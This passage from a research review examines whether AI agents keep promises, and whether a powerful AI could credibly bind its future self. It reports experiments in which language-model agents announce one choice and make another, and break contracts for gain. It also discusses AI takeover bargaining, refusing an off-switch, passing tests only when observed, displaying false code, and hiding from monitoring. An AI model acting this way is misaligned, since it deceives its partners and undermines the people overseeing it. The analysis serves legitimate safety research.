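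The restaurant game also shows why a rate of broken promises can mislead. Five diners split the bill equally. Each gets 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but a diner who is the only one to order the expensive dish gets 6.8. GPT-5.2's agents kept ordering the expensive dish and earned 2 each. Llama-4-Maverick's agents broke their announcements about as often, but they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, so they earned almost 3 each.

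Models can also become more honest without becoming more cooperative. In a group that mixed Claude and GPT-5.2, both models at first usually announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they announced the expensive dish and ordered it. Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to about 4 out of 5, but they still earned only 2 each.

A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. When the Claude agents announced that they would order the cheap dish, the Llama agent tended to order it, but the Claude agents then ordered the expensive one. The gap lasted all ten rounds, even though the agents saw the results of each round and rated one another afterwards.

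### Written contracts without a court

A model might be more likely to keep to a detailed contract than to a one-line announcement. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol as customers and suppliers of a catering business. The customer pays and the supplier delivers in alternate weeks, and nobody enforces the contract.

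The models negotiated an agreement in 159 of 162 attempts. To test whether they would keep a contract, the researchers gave them 180 ready-made ones and paired each model with a program that kept its side for as long as the model did. The models broke the contract first in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role. The rate was no lower for contracts that were easier to fulfil.

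GPT-5.6 Sol had the worst record, breaking its contract in 90 percent of games as the customer. It typically withheld the final payment after all the food had arrived, when the supplier could no longer respond. This left it only about 6 percent better off than a program that kept its contracts. As suppliers, the three models broke between 16 and 42 percent of contracts. Some of these breaches were mistakes, but a Claude Opus 5 supplier deliberately stopped delivering once the remaining payments no longer covered its costs.

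These breaches followed an instruction to maximise the agent's own payoff. When the researchers told the models not to break a contract first, or gave them reasons to keep it such as future business with the same partner, breach rates fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, but the models also earned less. An agent's owner may therefore prefer to leave such an instruction out, and the other side usually can't see what the owner has told the agent. An agent's promise is then only as reliable as its owner's instructions, which the owner can change after the agent makes the promise.

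### Contracts that a program enforces

If models break promises because they gain by it, enforcement should help. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several remedies using six models and four games, including a version of the trust game. Without a remedy, the models consistently refused to cooperate. The most effective remedies were contracts that made payments depend on each player's actions and mediators to whom players could delegate their decisions. Repeated play also helped, but much less when partners kept changing.

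*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts between players of unequal strength. In its game, CT-Bench, two players cross a small board of coloured tiles, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each tile. A player gets 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip left over, but scores nothing if it doesn't reach the goal. On the unequal boards, the stronger player can reach the goal with its own chips, while the weaker one needs at least one chip from the stronger player.

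Without a contract, the players can promise to pay for each other's tiles later. On average, they broke 32 percent of these promises, either on purpose or because they had run out of chips. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1 percent and Qwen-3-30B broke 94 percent. The other models were GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen-3-235B. All six are now old, and each played only against copies of itself.

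In the enforced version, the players first negotiated which tiles each would pay for. Another model turned their agreement into a form that a program could execute, and both players had to accept it. The program then transferred the chips, and a player that could not pay scored zero. On unequal boards, these contracts raised the weaker player's average reward by 68 percent and did not significantly change the stronger player's.

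The stronger player could also have gained from the enforced contracts, but the stronger models often failed to bargain for much of the benefit. A chip is worth 5 points to its owner, but it can be worth about 70 to a partner who can't finish without it, so the stronger player could have asked for several chips in return for one. Instead, in 49 percent of these contracts, the models agreed to provide chips for equal numbers of tiles. In another version, players promised each other points, and stronger players that made take-it-or-leave-it offers negotiated an average gain of 7.4.

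Leaving the contract in ordinary language made the results worse. In this version, another model read the negotiation on every turn and decided whether the agreement covered the proposed move. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 79 percent of games with the program's contracts, 61 percent with no contract and 46 percent with contracts in ordinary language. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of tiles, usually slightly too few. Players with an ordinary-language contract more often assumed it was enough and didn't arrange the extra trades they needed.

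Neither player in CT-Bench had any power over the enforcer, and the same was true in the experiments where people were asked to post bonds. The stronger player didn't need its partner, but it couldn't take back a chip or rewrite the program.

### A contract with a way out

*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, although Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger ones. A seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a product for one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else wants the product. Once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer $1,000, and the seller does better to accept than to get nothing. A seller who expects this won't adapt the product.

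An option to buy at $15,000 can solve the problem. The buyer will use it only if the product is worth more than $15,000, so the seller has to adapt the product to make the sale, and earns $7,000 by doing so. But the option no longer protects the seller if the buyer can let it lapse and make a lower offer. The table compares the agents with people who played the same kind of game in an earlier experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz.

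| Contract | Pairs of people in which the seller adapted | Pairs of agents in which the seller adapted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 0% |
| Sale at a fixed price | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option, with no later offers | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option, with later offers allowed | 67.2% | 0% |

As the theory predicts, sellers adapted the product in all 288 games in which the option ruled out later offers, and in none of the others. They were right to be cautious in those other games, because when the researchers asked the buyer models what they would pay for a product the seller had already adapted, none offered more than $1,000.

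Sellers made the same choices when they weren't instructed to maximise profit. When the researchers changed the numbers so that the buyer would use the option even for an unadapted product, no seller adapted, so the sellers weren't simply repeating a textbook lesson that options protect investment. These were single games with fully stated payoffs, so they don't show how the agents would treat a long-term partner.

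Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that a renegotiable option helps people because its price affects what each side feels entitled to. The price had no such effect on these agents. The buyer agents broke no promise, because the contract allowed them to let the option lapse. But a company that replaces its negotiators with agents may find that contracts that used to work no longer do, even if nobody breaks them.

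The option that did work relies on a ban on later offers, which can be hard to maintain outside an experiment. If the seller hasn't adapted the product, it is still worth $10,000 to the buyer and nothing to anyone else, so both would gain from dropping the ban and trading at $5,000. The researchers' rules prevented this, but two companies could agree to cancel the clause, and a seller who expected that would again have no reason to adapt the product.

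## Whether a more powerful AI could bind its future self

The AI agents in those experiments often broke a promise within a single game. A promise that protected people from a very powerful AI would have to last for years, and the system that had to keep it might not be the one that made it.

### Four kinds of future self

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts in training. The model's "future self" can mean several things.

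| Future self | What could carry a promise over | Who controls that today |
|---|---|---|
| The same weights in a later conversation | A written record, or training on the promise | The developer, or the user who writes the prompt |
| A copy running elsewhere | The same record, given to every copy | Whoever runs the copies |
| A retrained version | Training that leaves the promise intact | The developer |
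| A successor that the AI helps to build | The successor's design and training | The developer, although the AI may influence the work |

A model doesn't remember one conversation in the next unless someone arranges it. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests ways to make agreements last with AI systems that secretly pursue their own aims. The model could write a summary for its developer to insert into later conversations, or the developer could train it on documents about the agreement. Either way, the developer decides what the model remembers, and could make it remember an agreement that never existed. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* warns that human control leaves AI systems in a very weak position to judge what is true.

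Some promises are harder for an AI to keep if it runs as many copies. According to the forum post *a taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned ais*, a single copy can hand over evidence that a model has been misbehaving, but a promise not to seize power requires nearly every copy to keep it whenever the stakes are high. If 1,000 copies each had an independent 0.1 percent chance of breaking the promise, there would be about a 63 percent chance that at least one would break it. Copies with the same weights would probably fail together, which makes a lone failure less likely but a mass failure more likely.

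Retraining can remove a model's promise. Patell and Guest point out that anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. Today's AI systems are therefore bound from outside, by developers who can retrain or shut down a model that breaks its promise. But a developer can just as easily retrain a model that would have kept its promise, so anyone relying on that promise is relying on the developer.

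### Goldstein's argument about shifting power

An AI might instead become so strong that its developer could no longer retrain it or switch it off. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that promises between people and AI systems would be hard to believe even before then, while the two sides were still roughly matched. He applies the same theory of war as Powell, in which a side that expects to weaken may attack first.

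Goldstein expects unusually large and sudden shifts in power because AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, sometimes gain new abilities abruptly, and may increasingly improve themselves. People would know that the AI they bargained with today might be far stronger next year.

Some of the most important bargains would shift power between the parties. Suppose people and an AI have 100 to divide, and a war would destroy 20 and give the rest to the winner. While people have an off-switch, they have a 70 percent chance of winning, so they would get 56 on average from a war and can insist on at least that much in a bargain. Without the switch, their chance of winning would fall to 20 percent and their average from a war to 16. If the AI offered them 65 to remove the switch, they would be unwise to accept, because the AI could then cut their share to 16.

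An AI without an off-switch would have the same reason to refuse one, since it could insist on at least 64 now but only 24 once people could turn it off. Goldstein thinks a dispute over whether an AI may improve itself would be equally hard to settle, because letting it improve a little would also let it become a little stronger.

This argument is weaker if power shifts slowly. Goldstein cites Fearon's finding that rational rivals may be able to keep the peace by bargaining when power shifts gradually, and he proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. But people would have to impose such a limit while they still could. It would keep the AI from becoming the stronger party, but it wouldn't make a stronger AI's promises more believable.

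Peace could also last without anyone having to trust a promise, if both sides benefit from it. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights so that they gain from trading with people. This protects people only while they produce something the AI wants and could not get more easily by force. He also suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic government, because democracies have rarely fought each other. That evidence comes from human states, and AI systems, unlike human citizens, could copy themselves before an election to gain votes.

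Goldstein deliberately leaves out AI systems vastly stronger than humanity, since they would lose almost nothing in a war. Such an AI would have little need to reassure anyone. So the promises worth studying are mostly those an AI would make before it became dominant, while people could still stop it or withhold something it needed.

### Values that others cannot inspect

An AI that firmly valued keeping its word would not need a penalty to make it do so, but it would still have to convince people that it held this value. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys ways advanced AI systems might make believable commitments. It mainly covers promises between AI systems, and most of the methods look weaker when the promise is made to people.

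Leskelä doubts that other intelligent agents will be able to read AI systems built with current methods, because training produces complicated networks that nobody designed piece by piece, rather than the tidy designs that early writers on AI safety often imagined. Biologists have mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and still mostly don't understand how they work together. Even if an AI later rebuilt itself in a form that others could read, it might first have hidden something in the outside world that would let it cheat.

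People could test the AI's behaviour instead. Suppose they start out 50 percent confident that its values are trustworthy. A trustworthy AI always passes the test, and an untrustworthy one passes 90 percent of the time because it can usually tell that it is being tested. A pass then raises their confidence to only about 53 percent. A long record of honesty also proves little if the stakes keep rising, as Leskelä notes, because an AI waiting for a large prize would behave well while the prizes were small.

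Leskelä proposes, among other things, that several AI systems jointly build an arbitrator, a much more capable system, to check one another's intentions. People dealing with an AI stronger than themselves would run into Hobbes's problem again, because an arbitrator able to check that AI's intentions would probably be stronger still, and people would need a reason to trust it.

Trust might instead pass along a chain. In Leskelä's example, agent A trusts B because they share many internal parts, and B trusts C because of their history, so A and C can deal through B. People might similarly ask a weaker AI they had tested thoroughly to vouch for a stronger one. But if each link is 90 percent reliable, a chain of two is about 81 percent reliable, and a stronger AI can more easily fool a weaker one.

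An AI's sincere values may also change. The *taxonomy of barriers* post mentions that ideas could spread from one AI to another, or that an AI could revise its values through reflection it endorses. So an AI could make a promise honestly but be wrong about what it will later want.

### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that agents could make reliable promises if each could read the program that would make the other's decision. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

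Now suppose each player submits a program that reads the other's code before it chooses. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe Tennenholtz's CliqueBot, which works as follows:

1. Compare the other program's text with its own.
2. If the two are identical, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If one player switched to a program that always defects, the two programs would no longer match, so CliqueBot would defect too and the switcher would get 1. A pair of programs is a "program equilibrium" if neither player can gain by submitting a different one. Two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium, so programs that can read each other's code can cooperate but won't necessarily do so.

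CliqueBot is fragile because an extra space in the other program makes it defect. Another program, DupocBot, searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Andrew Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that two DupocBots cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. DupocBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided its method of proof is sound.

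The theory assumes that the programs the players show are the ones that run. A stronger AI would control its own computers, so it could display CliqueBot while running a program that always defects. It would get 5, and anyone who believed the display would get 0. People would therefore need proof that the code they had read was the code in use and that the AI couldn't replace it afterwards. They would also need to know that the AI had no other system acting for it.

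Reading the code is difficult too. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models 239 short programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 percent of the time when comments were removed and the strategies' names were hidden. Newer models would probably do better, but a powerful AI's decision procedure would be far longer than these programs.

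In another of their experiments, agents wrote programs for repeated games and could read the code their opponent had used in the previous round. Only the agents told to deceive where it helped used feints, and they did not score much better than their opponents. All the agents used the same underlying model, so the result is little evidence of whether people could spot a trick written by something much cleverer than them.

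### A game in which the players swap roles

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) studied visible strategies in a setting closer to that of a dominant AI. One player, the dictator, has 60 and either splits it equally or keeps it all, and the recipient can do nothing about it. Before deciding, the dictator sees a plain-language description of how the recipient would behave as dictator. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both players' descriptions and decided what the dictator's strategy required.

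Each of the nine strategies played every other strategy and a copy of itself, in both roles. Under the scoring rule, extra money matters less to a player who already has some, so 30 is worth 3.43 points and 60 is worth 4.11. The total scores below come from Glass. The last column counts only the points each strategy earned as dictator, which can be calculated from the published decisions.

| Strategy | How it treats a recipient | Total score | Score as dictator only |
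|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Shares if the recipient would share with it | 59.1 | 31.6 |
| Cooperation coalition | Shares with cooperators, but not with those who share too freely | 59.0 | 35.0 |
| Chivalry | Treats the recipient as the recipient would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 | 33.6 |
| Generous | Always shares | 48.1 | 30.9 |
| Selfish | Always takes | 40.4 | 37.0 |

The selfish strategy came last of the nine because almost no other strategy shared with it when the roles changed. Two other language models agreed with more than 96 percent of the decisions, so the result doesn't depend much on which model acted as judge.

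But the selfish strategy earned the most in the dictator role. A permanently stronger AI would always be the dictator, so it would never be punished for its selfishness. Taking gains an AI 0.68 points, and being refused a share later loses it 3.43. Sharing is therefore the better choice only if the AI sees at least a 20 percent chance that it will one day depend on someone who punishes takers. If it valued every unit of money equally, it would gain 30 by taking and lose 30 from the later refusal, so it would have to be certain of the reversal.

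A powerful AI might expect such a reversal if it thought it would meet a stronger AI, perhaps its own successor, that would judge it by how it had treated people. This would give it some reason for restraint, but people couldn't easily tell how likely it thought such a meeting was. Glass also notes that players in the game can read strategies with certainty, whereas a real AI may behave well only because it knows it is being examined.

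### Stakes that people could hold

If the roles never change, people could try to hold something the AI values as a hostage. Goldstein doubts that there is an obvious hostage, since AI systems may have no civilians or cities. An AI can also copy itself, so threatening one copy may put little at risk. He mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal for a published list of "prices" for attacks between nuclear rivals. In the AI version, if a human city were lost, the AI might lose a particular cluster of computers.

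Computers are a better stake than copies because an AI can't duplicate them instantly. People wouldn't need to keep the computers from the AI forever, as long as they could destroy them before it took control. In the bond inequality, that keeps r, the chance that a cheat recovers its stake, well below 1. But the stake becomes a smaller share of the AI's computing power as the AI builds more computers. If people can disable 80 percent of that power today but only 5 percent after the AI has built its own factories, the threat becomes a much weaker deterrent without the AI breaking any agreement.

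People can hold an AI's stake more securely while the AI is still weak. Redwood Research proposes a foundation, run by trustees, that would hold money for an AI in return for its help in making later systems safe. The foundation would invest most of the money until people had better tools for judging whether the AI had helped as agreed.

Suppose an early AI has a 1 percent chance of eventually controlling everything, which it values at 100. An attempt to take control is then worth 1 to it. If people promise it something it values at 2 for giving up the attempt, and it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that they will keep their promise, the deal is worth 1.6 and it should accept. An AI with a 50 percent chance of taking control would need an offer worth more than 62.5, given the same 80 percent chance. If AI capabilities jump suddenly, there may be little time between these two situations.

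An early AI's promise not to seize power later would still be hard to rely on, because the AI might grow strong enough to take the foundation's money too. It could instead give people help that no later version could take back, such as telling them about a flaw in their computer security or showing them how it has been avoiding their monitoring. People can often check such help immediately, so they don't have to trust the AI as much as they would if it made a promise.

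### Abilities that an AI gives up

An AI could try to make its promise believable by removing its ability to break it, for example by deleting what it knows about designing weapons. Patell and Guest explain that this may not last because dangerous abilities can emerge as a by-product of general ability. Developers would therefore have to keep suppressing them as the system improved. An AI that remained excellent at science could relearn what it had deleted.

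Rebuilding an ability might take time, which could give people a chance to notice. Suppose it takes six months, and monthly inspections each have an independent 50 percent chance of detecting the work. The chance that at least one detects it is about 98 percent. Detection helps only if people can still respond, because an AI that could already defeat them would lose nothing by being caught.

Building the limit into hardware would be more convincing. Patell and Guest discuss proposed mechanisms on AI chips that could stop a system from having certain abilities, though the technology might take several years to develop. An AI that designed and made its own chips could leave the mechanism out, so people would also need to control or inspect chip production.

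Leskelä suggests that simple automatic devices can be easier to trust than complicated minds, because others can see how the devices work. But an intelligent agent can arrange the surroundings of a simple device so that it never operates. A device simple enough for people to understand may also be unable to express a promise such as "do not undermine human self-government", which covers more actions than anyone could list in advance.

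### Promises that pass to a successor

An AI could keep every promise it made and still build a successor that had promised nothing. Patell and Guest suggest a rule to prevent this. Each system would refuse to help build another unless the new one carried the same guarantee, including the rule itself. If every generation followed the rule, every successor would carry the guarantee.

Even a small chance of failure in each generation would compound. If each generation had a 99 percent chance of passing the guarantee on correctly, the guarantee would have about a 61 percent chance of surviving 50 generations. If each had a 95 percent chance, that figure would fall below 8 percent. People might replace their institutions only a few times in a century, but AI systems that design their own successors could go through many generations in a few years.

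The older system would also have to recognise whether the new one had inherited the guarantee. Redwood Research makes a related point about an AI that secretly tries to pass its own aims to its successor. If its developers failed to give it the aims they intended, the AI may not know how to do better with the next system, especially if it has to hide the work. A stronger AI working openly would have more time and better tools, but the system it was trying to control might soon be more capable than it was.

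The order of events may make this worse. Leskelä thinks early advanced systems could be bad at making credible commitments even if they surpass people in most other ways, and that later systems might redesign themselves to be more transparent. AI systems might then be able to make reliable promises to each other only after people had lost the power to demand any.

### Dangers of a promise that works

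A method that made an AI's promises unbreakable could also make its mistakes permanent. Developers currently reduce the risk of accidents partly by changing a model's goals when they find something wrong. Patell and Guest warn that a guarantee lasting through many generations would probably require suppressing developers' ability to make such changes. The same technique could lock in badly chosen principles as firmly as respect for other countries' sovereignty, and a dictator could deliberately use it to do so.

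One response is to wait until people understand more before making anything permanent. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that waiting also has a drawback, because some good bargains are possible only while neither side knows how things will turn out. Suppose people and an AI each have an even chance of ending up in control of all of some resource, and each values the whole at 100 and half at 80. An agreement to share equally is worth 80 to each of them, while leaving the matter to chance is worth 50. Once one side has won, sharing would leave it with 80 instead of 100, so it has no reason to agree.

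Even well-meant commitments can clash. In Glass's game, the Cooperation coalition refuses to share with players who always share, because their generosity supports selfish players. Chivalry punishes anyone who mistreats those who always share. Both strategies favour cooperation, but they take from each other whenever they meet, so each earns 4.11 over two rounds instead of the 6.87 it would have earned from mutual sharing. Two AI systems that had made their rules irrevocable could not resolve such a dispute as people could, by talking it through and changing their minds.

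An AI able to bind itself could also commit to carrying out threats. Leskelä thinks promises may be easier to make believable than threats, because the other side has to help check a complicated commitment, and the target of a threat has good reason to refuse. A kidnapper can't hire a lawyer to draft an enforceable contract to kill a hostage. But simple automatic devices need little checking and work well for threats of destruction.

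A more powerful AI's threats would often be believable even if it couldn't bind itself, so being able to do so would probably make its promises more credible than it would its threats. The exception is a threat that would badly hurt the AI if carried out. If it threatened to destroy a power grid that it also used, it might be bluffing, but not if it had built a device that would destroy the grid automatically.

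Some of these dangers would be smaller if the people a promise protected could release the AI from it, as in Schelling's account of promises. They could then correct a mistake that the AI could not correct alone. But a stronger AI might persuade or frighten them into releasing it. Requiring the consent of many independent groups would make this harder, but it would also slow the correction of honest mistakes.
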